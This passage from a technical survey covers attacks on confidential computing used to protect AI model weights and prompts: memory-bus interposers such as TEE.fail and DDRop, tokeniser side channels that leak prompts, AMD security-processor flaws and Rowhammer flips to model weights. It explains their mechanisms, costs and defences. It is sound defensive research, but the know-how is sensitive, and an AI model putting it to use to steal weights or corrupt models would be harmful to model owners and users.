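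*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes the NPU in the protected environment without moving its driver into TrustZone. A hypervisor running underneath Android gives the model its own protected virtual machine. The hypervisor takes control of the NPU away from Android and gives it directly to this virtual machine, where the chip maker's existing driver runs unchanged. It also restricts the NPU to the virtual machine's memory, so Android can't use the NPU to read the weights.

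Moon and colleagues also strip out software that the model doesn't need, which shrinks the trusted computing base. They plan the network's operations so that the virtual machine rarely has to hand control back to Android, because each such exit takes time. On a commercial Rockchip processor with an NPU, they report a slowdown close to zero.

ASGARD protects the model from an owner who controls Android, but not from one who attacks the hardware. The hypervisor blocks access to the model's memory but doesn't encrypt it, so somebody who could read the memory chip would find the weights there. TrustZone by itself has the same limit, because it also works by refusing access. In many phones the memory package sits directly on top of the processor's, which makes the wires between them hard to reach. But they still run between two packages, and the owner can work on them at home for as long as they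 like. ASGARD is therefore well suited to stopping pirates who want an easy copy, but not a rival with a laboratory.

### Apple plans for a server that somebody opens

An iPhone sends requests that are too demanding for its chip to Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs on servers with Apple processors. Apple operates the servers, and the main secret is the user's data. The servers have a hardware root of trust like the iPhone's, and the phone encrypts each request for servers whose attested software appears in a public log.

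Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the company's description of the design, has an unusual threat model. It includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server who can defeat some of the hardware protections and perhaps extract the data being processed. The design tries to make this attack expensive to repeat, easy to notice and hard to aim at a particular user, but Apple doesn't claim that the chip would stop it.

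Apple's first measures cover how the servers are built and delivered. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before it seals each server and activates a switch that detects whether the server is opened. It inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre, where several teams compare records while an outside observer watches. A server receives a certificate for its keys only after this inspection, and phones do not send data to a server without a certificate.

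Apple's other measures, which it calls target diffusion, are meant to protect users if an attacker compromises a few servers despite these defenses. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the phone presents a single-use credential that proves it may use the service without identifying its owner. The system that assigns requests to servers therefore can't identify the sender, so it can't steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server.

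Suppose, for illustration, that the service has 1,000 servers and an attacker has opened one. If requests are spread evenly, the attacker sees about one in 1,000. To read a particular politician's requests, the attacker would have to wait for one to reach that server by chance, then recognise it from its contents. The attack could still expose many other people's data, which is why Apple also relies on inspections and has the servers delete each user's data after responding.

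Target diffusion works because each server handles only a small share of the users' data. It would do much less to protect a company's weights from a cloud provider, because every server that runs a model needs a complete copy of it.

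## What can an attacker on the memory bus do to current servers?

The processor that works with a confidential GPU uses ordinary memory modules in sockets, so someone who can open the server can fit an interposer and watch or alter the traffic. MgX, TNPU and GuardNN (with its integrity protection on) would detect data that an interposer changed or replayed. The Intel and AMD processors that cloud providers use often can't detect this, and researchers published four cheap attacks on them between September 2025 and September 2026.

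### Why servers lost the hash tree

Academic designers still tend to treat the bus as hostile. For example, *YAVIN* (2026), a design for computing inside memory, trusts the processor and the memory chips but not the wires between them. It assumes an attacker can read every message on those wires, inject new ones and replay old ones.

Intel's original SGX, which ran on PCs, could also withstand such an attacker because of its counters and hash tree. Intel removed both for its larger servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains why. Developers had begun to put whole applications inside SGX, which required far more protected memory. Storing more counters on the chip would have enlarged that memory only in proportion to the number of counters. Each extra level of the tree would have multiplied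 it by eight, but would also have added memory accesses and slowed programs.

According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB. By Intel's rule of eight, that would have taken four more tree levels. At the 27% overhead worked out earlier for 64-byte blocks, the tags, counters and tree for 1 TB would also fill about 270 GB. Because a server processor's writes follow no fixed schedule, it can't use MgX's shortcut.

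Intel's server processors therefore use AES-XTS, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Johnson and colleagues compare the two versions in a table. Both keep data confidential, intact and fresh against software attackers. Against attackers with hardware, the server version guarantees neither integrity nor freshness, and a footnote limits its confidentiality to attackers who see the ciphertext only once, and not while the system is changing the data. An interposer can observe the ciphertext repeatedly, so the confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover it.

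Removing the tree also exposed SGX to aliases. An alias is a second address that leads to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use it to get around the processor's access checks. The tree used to catch changes made this way. Intel replaced it with two lower-overhead measures. The processor marks protected data with a spare bit in error-correcting memory, and firmware checks for overlapping addresses when the server starts.

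Intel did keep counter-mode encryption with integrity and replay protection on the exposed link between two processors in the same server. Messages on that link exist only in transit, so the processors presumably don't have to store a counter for each one.

### Four attacks and their price

For a long time, cost was a reasonable argument against worrying about the bus. In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched the unencrypted addresses on a server's memory bus and worked out a program's access patterns. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for an estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. The attacks since then have been much cheaper:

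| Attack | What the interposer does | Cost | Software the attacker must control | Missing guarantee | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap (DDR4, September 2025) | Watches encrypted data | Under $1,000 | The host's system software | Encryption that changes with each write | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (DDR4, September 2025) | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | The host's system software | Integrity and freshness | Read and write access to SGX memory, and a break of AMD SEV-SNP |
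| TEE.fail (DDR5, October 2025) | Watches encrypted data | Under $1,000 | The operating system's kernel | Encryption that changes with each write | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (DDR5, September 2026) | Discards writes | $159 in parts | The hypervisor and BIOS | Freshness | A TDX victim's memory, and a forged TDX measurement |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. TEEs exist to protect data from an attacker who already controls the host's software, so the requirements in the software column are only a small obstacle. Beyond that control, the attacker only needs to visit the machine.

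### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, works because AES-XTS is deterministic. Suppose a program keeps writing either "healthy" or "ill" to the same address. An attacker on the bus sees only two ciphertexts. Once they learn which is which, perhaps by submitting a scan whose result they know, they can read every later diagnosis. Intel (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext.

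The researchers used such a dictionary to extract the key that signs a server's SGX attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the extraction took under 45 minutes. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Anyone with the key can pass off an ordinary computer as genuine SGX hardware. The researchers joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret seed that the network gives only to trusted nodes.

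Battering RAM can interfere with memory traffic as well as observe it. It grew out of a 2024 attack on memory modules, described in *BadRAM* by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, which used about $10 of equipment to create memory aliases and break the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD then added a check for aliases, a defence that Intel's servers already had. The Battering RAM interposer defeats this kind of check by behaving normally while the server starts. It redirects addresses later, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told the security news site The Hacker News (2025).

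Redirection is especially damaging on SGX because the processor encrypts every enclave with the same key, as Johnson and colleagues mention. The address is the only other thing that affects the ciphertext, so an attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext, wait until an enclave of their own occupies the same address, and put the copy back. The processor then decrypts the victim's data for the attacker. Intel accepts that Battering RAM gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says the board cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

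The two research teams consider their attacks complementary. In a comparison quoted by The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mostly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity. Both were limited to DDR4, so a customer with newer servers could still hope that faster memory would protect against these attacks.

### TEE.fail and a key read from one signature

TEE.fail ended that hope four weeks later. Chuang and colleagues watched DDR5 traffic with an interposer that they say a hobbyist could make with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They read the signals with a logic analyser that was cheap because it was outdated.

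The interposer covers only one memory channel, but Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules to enable TDX. The researchers first worked out which addresses the processor sends to which module. They then changed the kernel so that the data they wanted would go to the module they were watching. The changed kernel also let them pause the victim at chosen moments and force its data out of the processor's caches, since data that stays in a cache never reaches the bus.

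They attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel program whose key is the basis for trusting all the SGX and TDX reports from a machine. To sign something, the program picks a one-time secret number k and uses it in a long calculation on an elliptic curve. The code speeds this up by preparing a table of intermediate results and looking up one entry for each small group of bits in k. If it takes four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, matched every lookup to an entry, and read off k.

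A signature leaks the private key to anyone who knows its k. In the ECDSA scheme, the signer publishes two numbers, r and s, where:

s = k⁻¹ · (z + r·d) mod n

Here z is a hash of the message, d the private key and n a large public prime. Rearranging gives:

d = r⁻¹ · (s·k − z) mod n

With toy values of n = 11, z = 4, r = 5, s = 2 and k = 3, sk − z is 2. The private key d is 7, the only number from 0 to 10 for which 5·d leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. The real attack also needed only one signature.

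Cryptographers normally protect such code by making its timing and memory addresses independent of the secret. That didn't help here because the encrypted values themselves leaked information. The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the ciphertext off the memory bus.

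Reports differ on how long TEE.fail takes. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack, while the Ritual engineer gives about 15 minutes. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, although the attacker also needs time to prepare the software.

With the stolen key, the researchers could forge any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE. The forged reports passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate", because the key came from a machine with every available patch.

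### DDRop and the writes that never arrive

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, and TEE.fail had to slow down the memory bus so that its old equipment could keep up, which a careful operator might notice. DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows how to interfere with DDR5 at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

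A DDR5 module discards a command that arrives with an error and alerts the processor. The DDRop board causes such an error and suppresses the alert. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, while the old data remains in memory and still decrypts correctly. The parts for one board and its controller cost $159, not counting labour or research. After one short visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else in software.

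An attacker can benefit from discarding a write that was meant to erase something. TDX keeps a page table for each confidential virtual machine, which records the physical memory the machine may use. When the table grows, Intel's trusted firmware fills the new page with empty entries. If DDRop discards those writes, the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker has arranged to be valid entries of their own. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

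They used this access to turn on a victim's debug mode. TDX normally blocks the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's memory, but allows it if the owner has marked the machine for debugging. The attacker's machine overwrites the victim's settings with data encrypted under a different key, so the settings decrypt to noise and the debug bit has an even chance of coming out as 1. The chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor copies out the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original settings. The victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

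An attacker could also forge a virtual machine's launch measurement. They start a machine with a backdoor, then overwrite its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. When the machine requests a report, the firmware signs the false value. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack doesn't use a stolen key. Genuine, up-to-date firmware produces the signature, so replacing keys wouldn't prevent it.

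### A stolen processor key and a borrowed GPU

None of these attacks breaks into a GPU, but the customer's trust in the GPU also depends on the virtual machine that controls it. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that confidential virtual machines are the trust anchor for NVIDIA's confidential computing.

Chuang and colleagues tested what happens when that anchor fails, using dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX. They forged the processor's report with their stolen Intel key and supplied a genuine GPU report from a different computer, which the software accepted as coming from their own machine. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications, a language model front end and a tool for hosting programming notebooks, without any TEE protection.

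The GPU's report was accurate, because a real NVIDIA GPU somewhere was running approved firmware in confidential mode, but the report didn't show that this GPU was in the computer that answered the user. Legitimate software in a confidential virtual machine would check the GPU attached to it, but if the processor's report is forged, the customer no longer knows that such software is running.

An attacker could try the same trick on a model owner's key server, using a forged processor report and a GPU report from a rented machine. If the server checked nothing else, it would release the model's key. Weights copied this way would remain useful even after Intel revoked the stolen processor key. Chuang and colleagues didn't report stealing a company's weights, but their experiment included the step that attestation should have prevented.

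Reading weights directly off the bus is harder. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which is 16 one-byte weights. These have too many possible combinations for an attacker to build a dictionary of them, except in special cases such as runs of zeros. Intel's description of the attack accordingly refers to "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. A passive attacker is better off stealing a key. DDRop doesn't have this limit, because debug mode reveals the virtual machine's memory in plaintext, including any weights held there before the software sends them to the GPU.

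### Out of scope

Intel responded to the DDR4 attacks by citing its 2021 paper. Intel said it wouldn't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because AES-XTS encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the DDR5 attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

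The companies are right about what they had documented. Intel's footnote on confidentiality describes WireTap's method more than four years before anyone published it.

But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the scope argument similarly, saying that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. The provider's technicians can open the server whenever they like, so a TEE that keeps out only the provider's administrators does not fully provide that protection.

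The threat models of the chips in a single server don't match either. NVIDIA promises protection against an interposer on the memory bus, but Intel and AMD exclude that attack from the threat models of the processors that NVIDIA's GPUs depend on. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's document could easily expect more protection from the server than the processor's maker offers.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware of Google's confidential virtual machines, doubts that the technology should try to exclude the operator. The Ritual engineer quotes her view that its purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". The technology meets this more modest goal well when a provider could otherwise comply with an order by running a software command. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion among the ways an attacker might get an interposer installed,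 and the device's $159 price will not deter a government.

### Repairing the encryption

Encryption that changes with each write would directly counter WireTap and TEE.fail, because an observer couldn't build a dictionary. SGX on PCs had this, but Intel has discontinued it. Existing servers can't get this encryption through an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode, the processor's updatable internal code, can't change the memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

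Ciphertext that changes with every write wouldn't stop DDRop by itself, because the interposer could discard both the write to the data and the write to its counter. The processor would still need a hash tree or an equivalent.

An option with less overhead would be to build a tree over a small region and keep only the most sensitive secrets there, much as TNPU does with its version numbers. Putting Intel's signing enclave in such a region would probably have stopped the theft of the attestation key. But the region would also have to hold each application's keys. Chuang and colleagues showed this by attacking Secret Network again, this time without touching Intel's enclave. They read a node's private key from the application's own enclave and used it to get the master key for the whole network.

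Intel recommends using cryptographic integrity mode against alias attacks like Battering RAM. In this mode, the processor stores an authentication tag with the data and checks it on each read. Data written under one virtual machine's key then fails the check when the processor reads it under another's. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but Intel says the two DDR4 attacks were specific to the third generation. The mode can therefore help newer machines resist similar attacks, but it can't help the machines on which researchers demonstrated Battering RAM.

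The mode only partly protects against DDRop. It stops the attacker from corrupting a victim's settings, because the two have different keys. It doesn't stop the attacker from forging a measurement, because the attacker's virtual machine changes its own record under its own key, so the tag is correct. TDX uses a weaker mode, logical integrity, by default, so customers who want this partial protection have to make sure that the operator has turned on the stronger mode. Tags don't protect against TEE.fail, because it only reads data.

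The BadRAM paper lists one other thorough remedy, which is to integrate memory closely with the processor, as GPUs with HBM already do. It describes such memory as inflexible and limited in size, which matters for a server whose customers may want a terabyte of memory.

### Knowing which machine it is

Since the encryption won't change soon, several groups have tried to make sure that a server is somewhere nobody can fit an interposer. Ordinary attestation doesn't help because, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud*, it certifies what code is running but not where. A server in an attacker's garage produces the same kind of report as one in a guarded data centre.

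The simplest solution is a list of known machines. Every processor of this kind has a unique identifier, which appears in its report or in the certificate for its key. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, the organisation that owns the servers signs a certificate for each identifier. A customer checks the report as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier has a certificate from an organisation they trust. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

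The list still works after a thief steals a key from an unlisted machine, because the processor maker's certificate ties each key to one chip. The thief can forge reports for that chip but not for a chip on the list. Checking the list would also have caught the TEE.fail researchers' forged processor report, provided their server wasn't listed. It would catch a DDRop attacker's backdoored virtual machine for the same reason.

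A machine can be compromised before it joins the list. An attacker might extract its key during shipping, wait for the owner to certify the machine, then forge reports in its name. Sakurai leaves supply-chain tampering outside the threat model but suggests resetting each server's SGX identity when it arrives, which generates new keys and makes the stolen one useless. The reset wouldn't remove an interposer left inside, so the owner would also have to check for one.

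Intel and AMD each have their own way to show who owns a machine. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a key that signs attestation reports in place of the chip's own key, which shows that the machine belongs to that provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement that a machine is theirs, but they work only with Intel's TEEs.

Rezabek and colleagues go further and tie the report to the data centre's hardware. Their design combines the processor's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. It checks that both describe the same running system, so an attacker can't combine valid reports from two computers, as the TEE.fail researchers did with the GPU. This enlarges the trusted computing base, since the module and its connection to the server can also have flaws. The module also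 adds a delay, though this hardly matters if the check happens once per session. According to Sakurai, it takes about 550 milliseconds to produce a report, or 300 in its virtual form.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a shared registry for owners who can't or won't sign for themselves. In the first half of 2026, only its lowest level was operating, where people visit a site to confirm that a particular processor is there. Checking this way is slow for a data centre with thousands of servers.

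The Ritual engineer also judged support from the large cloud providers to be uneven at that time. Microsoft's Azure signed a statement that a virtual machine was running in its cloud, but customers couldn't easily check the software layer underneath. Google didn't sign one for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, so the engineer could start Google's published firmware in a "basement lab" and get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Amazon's Nitro had the simplest signed report of the three, but it doesn't encrypt memory or claim to keep out Amazon itself.

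### What a guarded building adds

All of these schemes depend on the physical security of the building. The large providers' data centres have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so a stranger can't walk in and remove memory modules. For a company that mainly fears outside thieves, a processor on a major provider's list is probably good protection against all four attacks.

It is weaker against people who already have access. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can touch the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues instead argue that a provider would lose far more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers. That is plausible for the provider as a company, but less so for a technician, who might gain more from a bribe than they would lose by being fired. The weights of a leading model would justify a very large bribe.

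DDRop weakens the Ritual engineer's argument that such an attack would be "loud" because several people would have to bring equipment past the guards, install it on a running server and get the data out. The DDRop board is small and runs at normal speed, and the person who installs it doesn't have to come back for the data. Someone would still have to get it inside and leave it there, so regular inspections of the servers could find it.

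Using several providers helps a company check its model's answers but increases the risk that the weights are stolen. The company can run the same model with two providers and compare the results, so a dishonest provider would have to make its answers match the honest one's. The risk of theft increases because each provider holds a copy of the weights and a thief needs only one.

The blockchain networks were the most exposed to these attacks, since many had let anyone with a valid report join from any location. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so. Model owners who rent servers can likewise release keys only to listed machines in buildings they trust. The maker of the medical scanner can't, because the scanner is in the building of the customer, who is the suspected attacker. The maker needs a chip that keeps the weights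 in its own package or checks that its external memory is fresh.

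## Which attacks need no physical access at all?

Physical security can keep out people with interposers, but it doesn't stop attacks from software that the cloud provider already runs on the server. That software can leak protected data or change a model's answers without anyone touching the hardware. Some of these attacks violate a security guarantee from the chip's maker. Others exploit a weakness that the maker excluded from its threat model, which usually leaves the customer to deal with it.

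### Reading a prompt from memory accesses

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and looks up a number for each one. The tokeniser typically runs on the main processor, even in a service with a confidential GPU. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts from a virtual machine under Intel TDX by watching which parts of its memory the tokeniser used, even though that memory stayed encrypted throughout.

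They attacked llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. Its tokeniser keeps the vocabulary in a hash map, which sorts the entries into thousands of numbered buckets. A public function turns a piece of text into a bucket number, and the tokeniser then reads through that bucket's entries until it finds a match. In the paper's example, "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813, where the tokeniser reads the entry for "PAINT", then the one for "Hello", and stops. Each entry has its own address, so anyone who can see the address where the search stopped can identify the word.

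The arithmetic in a network doesn't leak text this way because, as the GuardNN paper argues, a layer reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the input. A lookup, however, reads a different address for each word. The model also contains a lookup, because its first step fetches one row of a large table of weights for each token. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, a row of 16-bit numbers takes up 4,096 bytes, the size of a standard page of memory. A confidential GPU keeps this table in its protected region, but if the model runs on the processor, the host may be able to watch these accesses too.

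TDX doesn't show the host any addresses directly, but the hypervisor can find out which pages of memory a virtual machine uses by blocking them, a feature that is useful when moving the machine to another server. If the machine touches a blocked page, the processor stops it and reports to the hypervisor which page it tried to access. The hypervisor unblocks that page, keeps the others blocked and lets the machine continue until the next stop. To narrow the location down to 64 bytes, the hypervisor then tries to read the same physical memory itself. It gets no data, but the way the attempt fails shows whether the virtual machine has just used those 64 bytes.

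The attacker first has to find out which page holds each token's entry. Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens were spread over 2,175 pages. Hornetz and colleagues sent the service their own prompts, for example one token repeated ten times and then twenty times, and looked for pages with twice as many accesses the second time. This took about six hours, but the layout doesn't change until the program restarts. Once they had the layout, a single trace was enough to recover a user's prompt.

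The researchers tested the attack on 500 questions from a standard collection. On average, 91.5% of the characters in each recovered prompt were correct for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. The attack recovered 287 prompts perfectly for Llama and 316 for Gemma. The raw traces also contain fragments that the tokeniser tried, so the researchers had another language model pick out the prompt. They skipped that step in a test with 500 invented customer profiles and still found the complete credit card details in 79.2% of the traces for Llama and 93.6% for Gemma. The test machine handled one prompt at a time, and a busy server that tokenises many at once would probably give a messier trace.

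The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies that fine-tune a public model usually keep its public vocabulary, so encrypting the weights doesn't help. Hornetz and colleagues tried three Xeon processors, each from a different generation, and all three were vulnerable. They say on the project's website that they warned Intel in November 2025, along with Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

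Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels that come from sharing a processor, including the one used in the TDXRay attack, and makes software developers responsible for them. *TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's reply that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. That is true, but llama.cpp's developers wrote a general-purpose tool and had little reason to expect anyone to watch its memory accesses.

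### What it costs to hide a lookup

The most thorough defence that Hornetz and colleagues tested is a data-oblivious map, a table that produces the same pattern of memory accesses whichever entry the program looks up. Its lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as those in an ordinary hash map, but ordinary lookups are so fast that this is still only microseconds per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that comes to a few milliseconds, and the model itself normally takes far longer to answer. The researchers measured this on a desktop processor, not inside TDX, so the figures for a real service could differ.

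The map's entries must have a fixed size, and the longest token in Llama 3.2 takes 128 bytes. A limit of 16 bytes would exclude only 0.045% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text, but a limit of 8 bytes would exclude about 10%. Shorter entries save memory but require more lookups by the tokeniser.

Keeping the hash function secret would take less work, but an attacker might recover the secret or find an attack that doesn't depend on it. The virtual machine could also watch for unusually high numbers of stops and cache misses, which the attack causes. Intel could let customers switch off page blocking for machines that never move. It could also remove some of the other signals by changing how the cache treats two accesses to one address under different keys, but that would need new hardware.

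### Weights in the ciphertext

Two years before TDXRay, HyperTheft (2024) recovered a network's weights from patterns in encrypted memory. AMD's processors, like Intel's, encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail needed an interposer to exploit this on Intel's servers. They might not have needed one on AMD's. Wilke explains in a doctoral dissertation that SEV-SNP let the hypervisor read a virtual machine's encrypted memory but not write to it.

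A simplified case shows how ciphertext can reveal information about weights. Many networks replace negative results with zero, so a 16-byte block of results is sometimes all zeros. The host can recognise when the ciphertext for that block repeats. The weights determine which inputs produce the zeros, so a long enough record of repeats narrows down the possible weights.

*Heracles* (2025) describes a more active version of this attack. The hypervisor can make the processor move a virtual machine's pages, and the processor re-encrypts them for their new addresses. An attacker can use this to move known data to an address that held a secret and compare the two ciphertexts.

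Both attacks used access that SEV-SNP gave the hypervisor by design, so they exposed a flaw in the design more than a failure to enforce it. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding now removes the hypervisor's read access, and customers with sensitive weights should insist on it.

### A security processor that writes to the wrong place

The root of trust on an AMD server is a small processor inside the main chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP). When SEV-SNP starts, the PSP fills in the Reverse Map Table, which lists the owner and permitted uses of every page of memory. The main processor checks this table to keep the hypervisor out of customers' pages.

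The PSP writes to memory through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. The BIOS, the first software that the main processor runs, helps set up the routes. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces a family of attacks to this arrangement. The BIOS can safely choose the routes on an ordinary server, where everybody trusts it. SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as a possible attacker, but the PSP still relied on the routes the BIOS had chosen.

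*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, needs no physical access. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers changed the BIOS so that it left the routing settings unlocked, then redirected the PSP's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They used a card because they believe the PSP reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the right ones. SEV-SNP therefore started without an error, but part of the real table stayed empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

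The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. The researchers turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had it switched off, then used the PSP's debug commands to read and change the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the PSP signed reports that described the harmless software. Both tests also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

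Mior achieves much the same result as DDRop, but nobody has to install an interposer. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. A cloud provider has all three, but an intruder who had compromised only the hypervisor would still need control of the BIOS.

Mior breaks SEV-SNP using a hostile BIOS and hypervisor, which AMD designed it to withstand. The researchers ran the attack on one chip, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but couldn't test them because they had no way to change the BIOS on those machines. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. Cloud customers can't install these updates themselves, but they can refuse to send secrets to a server whose attestation report shows older firmware.

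### One repair after another

The fix for Mior is unlikely to be the last. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already attacked the start-up of the same table, on every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. Fabricked came next and misrouted the PSP's writes in a different way. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes that flaw to firmware that failed to check a lock, and rates its severity as medium (5.9). The ETH Zurich team says Mior is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix.

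Two more attacks in the family did not interfere with the table's start-up. BreakFAST redirected the PSP's writes to other parts of the chip, which let the attacker change settings with the PSP's privileges. In Staleus, the hypervisor turned off the mechanism that keeps the PSP's view of memory in step with the processor's caches. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* explains that the PSP may then copy an outdated page and lose the virtual machine's latest changes. This is a kind of replay that needs no access to the memory bus.

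The XCA researchers argue that Infinity Fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components and depend on each other in ways that nobody can test exhaustively, and the attacks so far support them. Other parts of the processor have had vulnerabilities too. *StackWarp* (2026) used a performance feature of AMD's processors to change the stack pointer inside a protected virtual machine. The stack pointer tells a program where its working data is, so an attacker who changes it can make the program misbehave.

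Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November 2026 as Mior, leaks data instead of changing it. The hypervisor starts a virtual machine in a way that is bound to fail. Before the start fails, the processor loads some of the machine's saved registers into its cache and leaves them there. To save time, the cache uses a short hash of an address to predict where its data is. *SKYFALL* describes how an attacker can use an address of their own with the same hash to access the leftover values.

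The researchers used this method to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine, though they had changed its kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead step through the machine's program until the key appeared. A model owner who keeps encrypted weights on a disk has a similar key.

Skyfall is a side channel inside a shared processor. According to Hornetz and colleagues, processor makers usually exclude such attacks from their threat models, but AMD assigned Skyfall a CVE number and released new microcode. The line between what makers promise to protect against and what they exclude therefore isn't always firm.

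### One wrong bit in a weight

An attacker who wants to spoil a model rather than steal it can sometimes do so without any access to the model's memory. Ordinary memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory, which makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. The program never writes to that cell and may have no permission to read it.

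How much damage a flip does depends on which bit it hits. Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

For a weight of 0.5, single flips have these effects:

| Change | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
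| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01110 | 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The first two flips would hardly affect the network's output. The last one multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a single input dominates the neuron's sum and the neuron passes an enormous number to the next layer. An attacker has many such bits to choose from, because the top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and nearly all weights fall in that range. Weights stored as eight-bit integers are less vulnerable, since a single flip can't change one by more than 128 steps.

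GPUHammer, a 2025 attack from the University of Toronto, caused such flips in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with memory chips outside its package. The attacker ran a program on the same GPU as the victim. A single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. In 2026, GPUBreach used flips to change a GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. This gave the attacker access to other programs' data on the GPU and, by also exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver, control of the host computer.

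Error-correcting memory stops the simplest of these attacks. It stores extra bits with each word of data, typically enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. It would have repaired the single flips in GPUHammer, but it is off by default on the A6000. Turning it on uses about 6% of the memory and can slow inference by up to 10%. Three or more flips in one word can get past this protection, and researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks on error-correcting memory in ordinary computers.

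### Flips in the program

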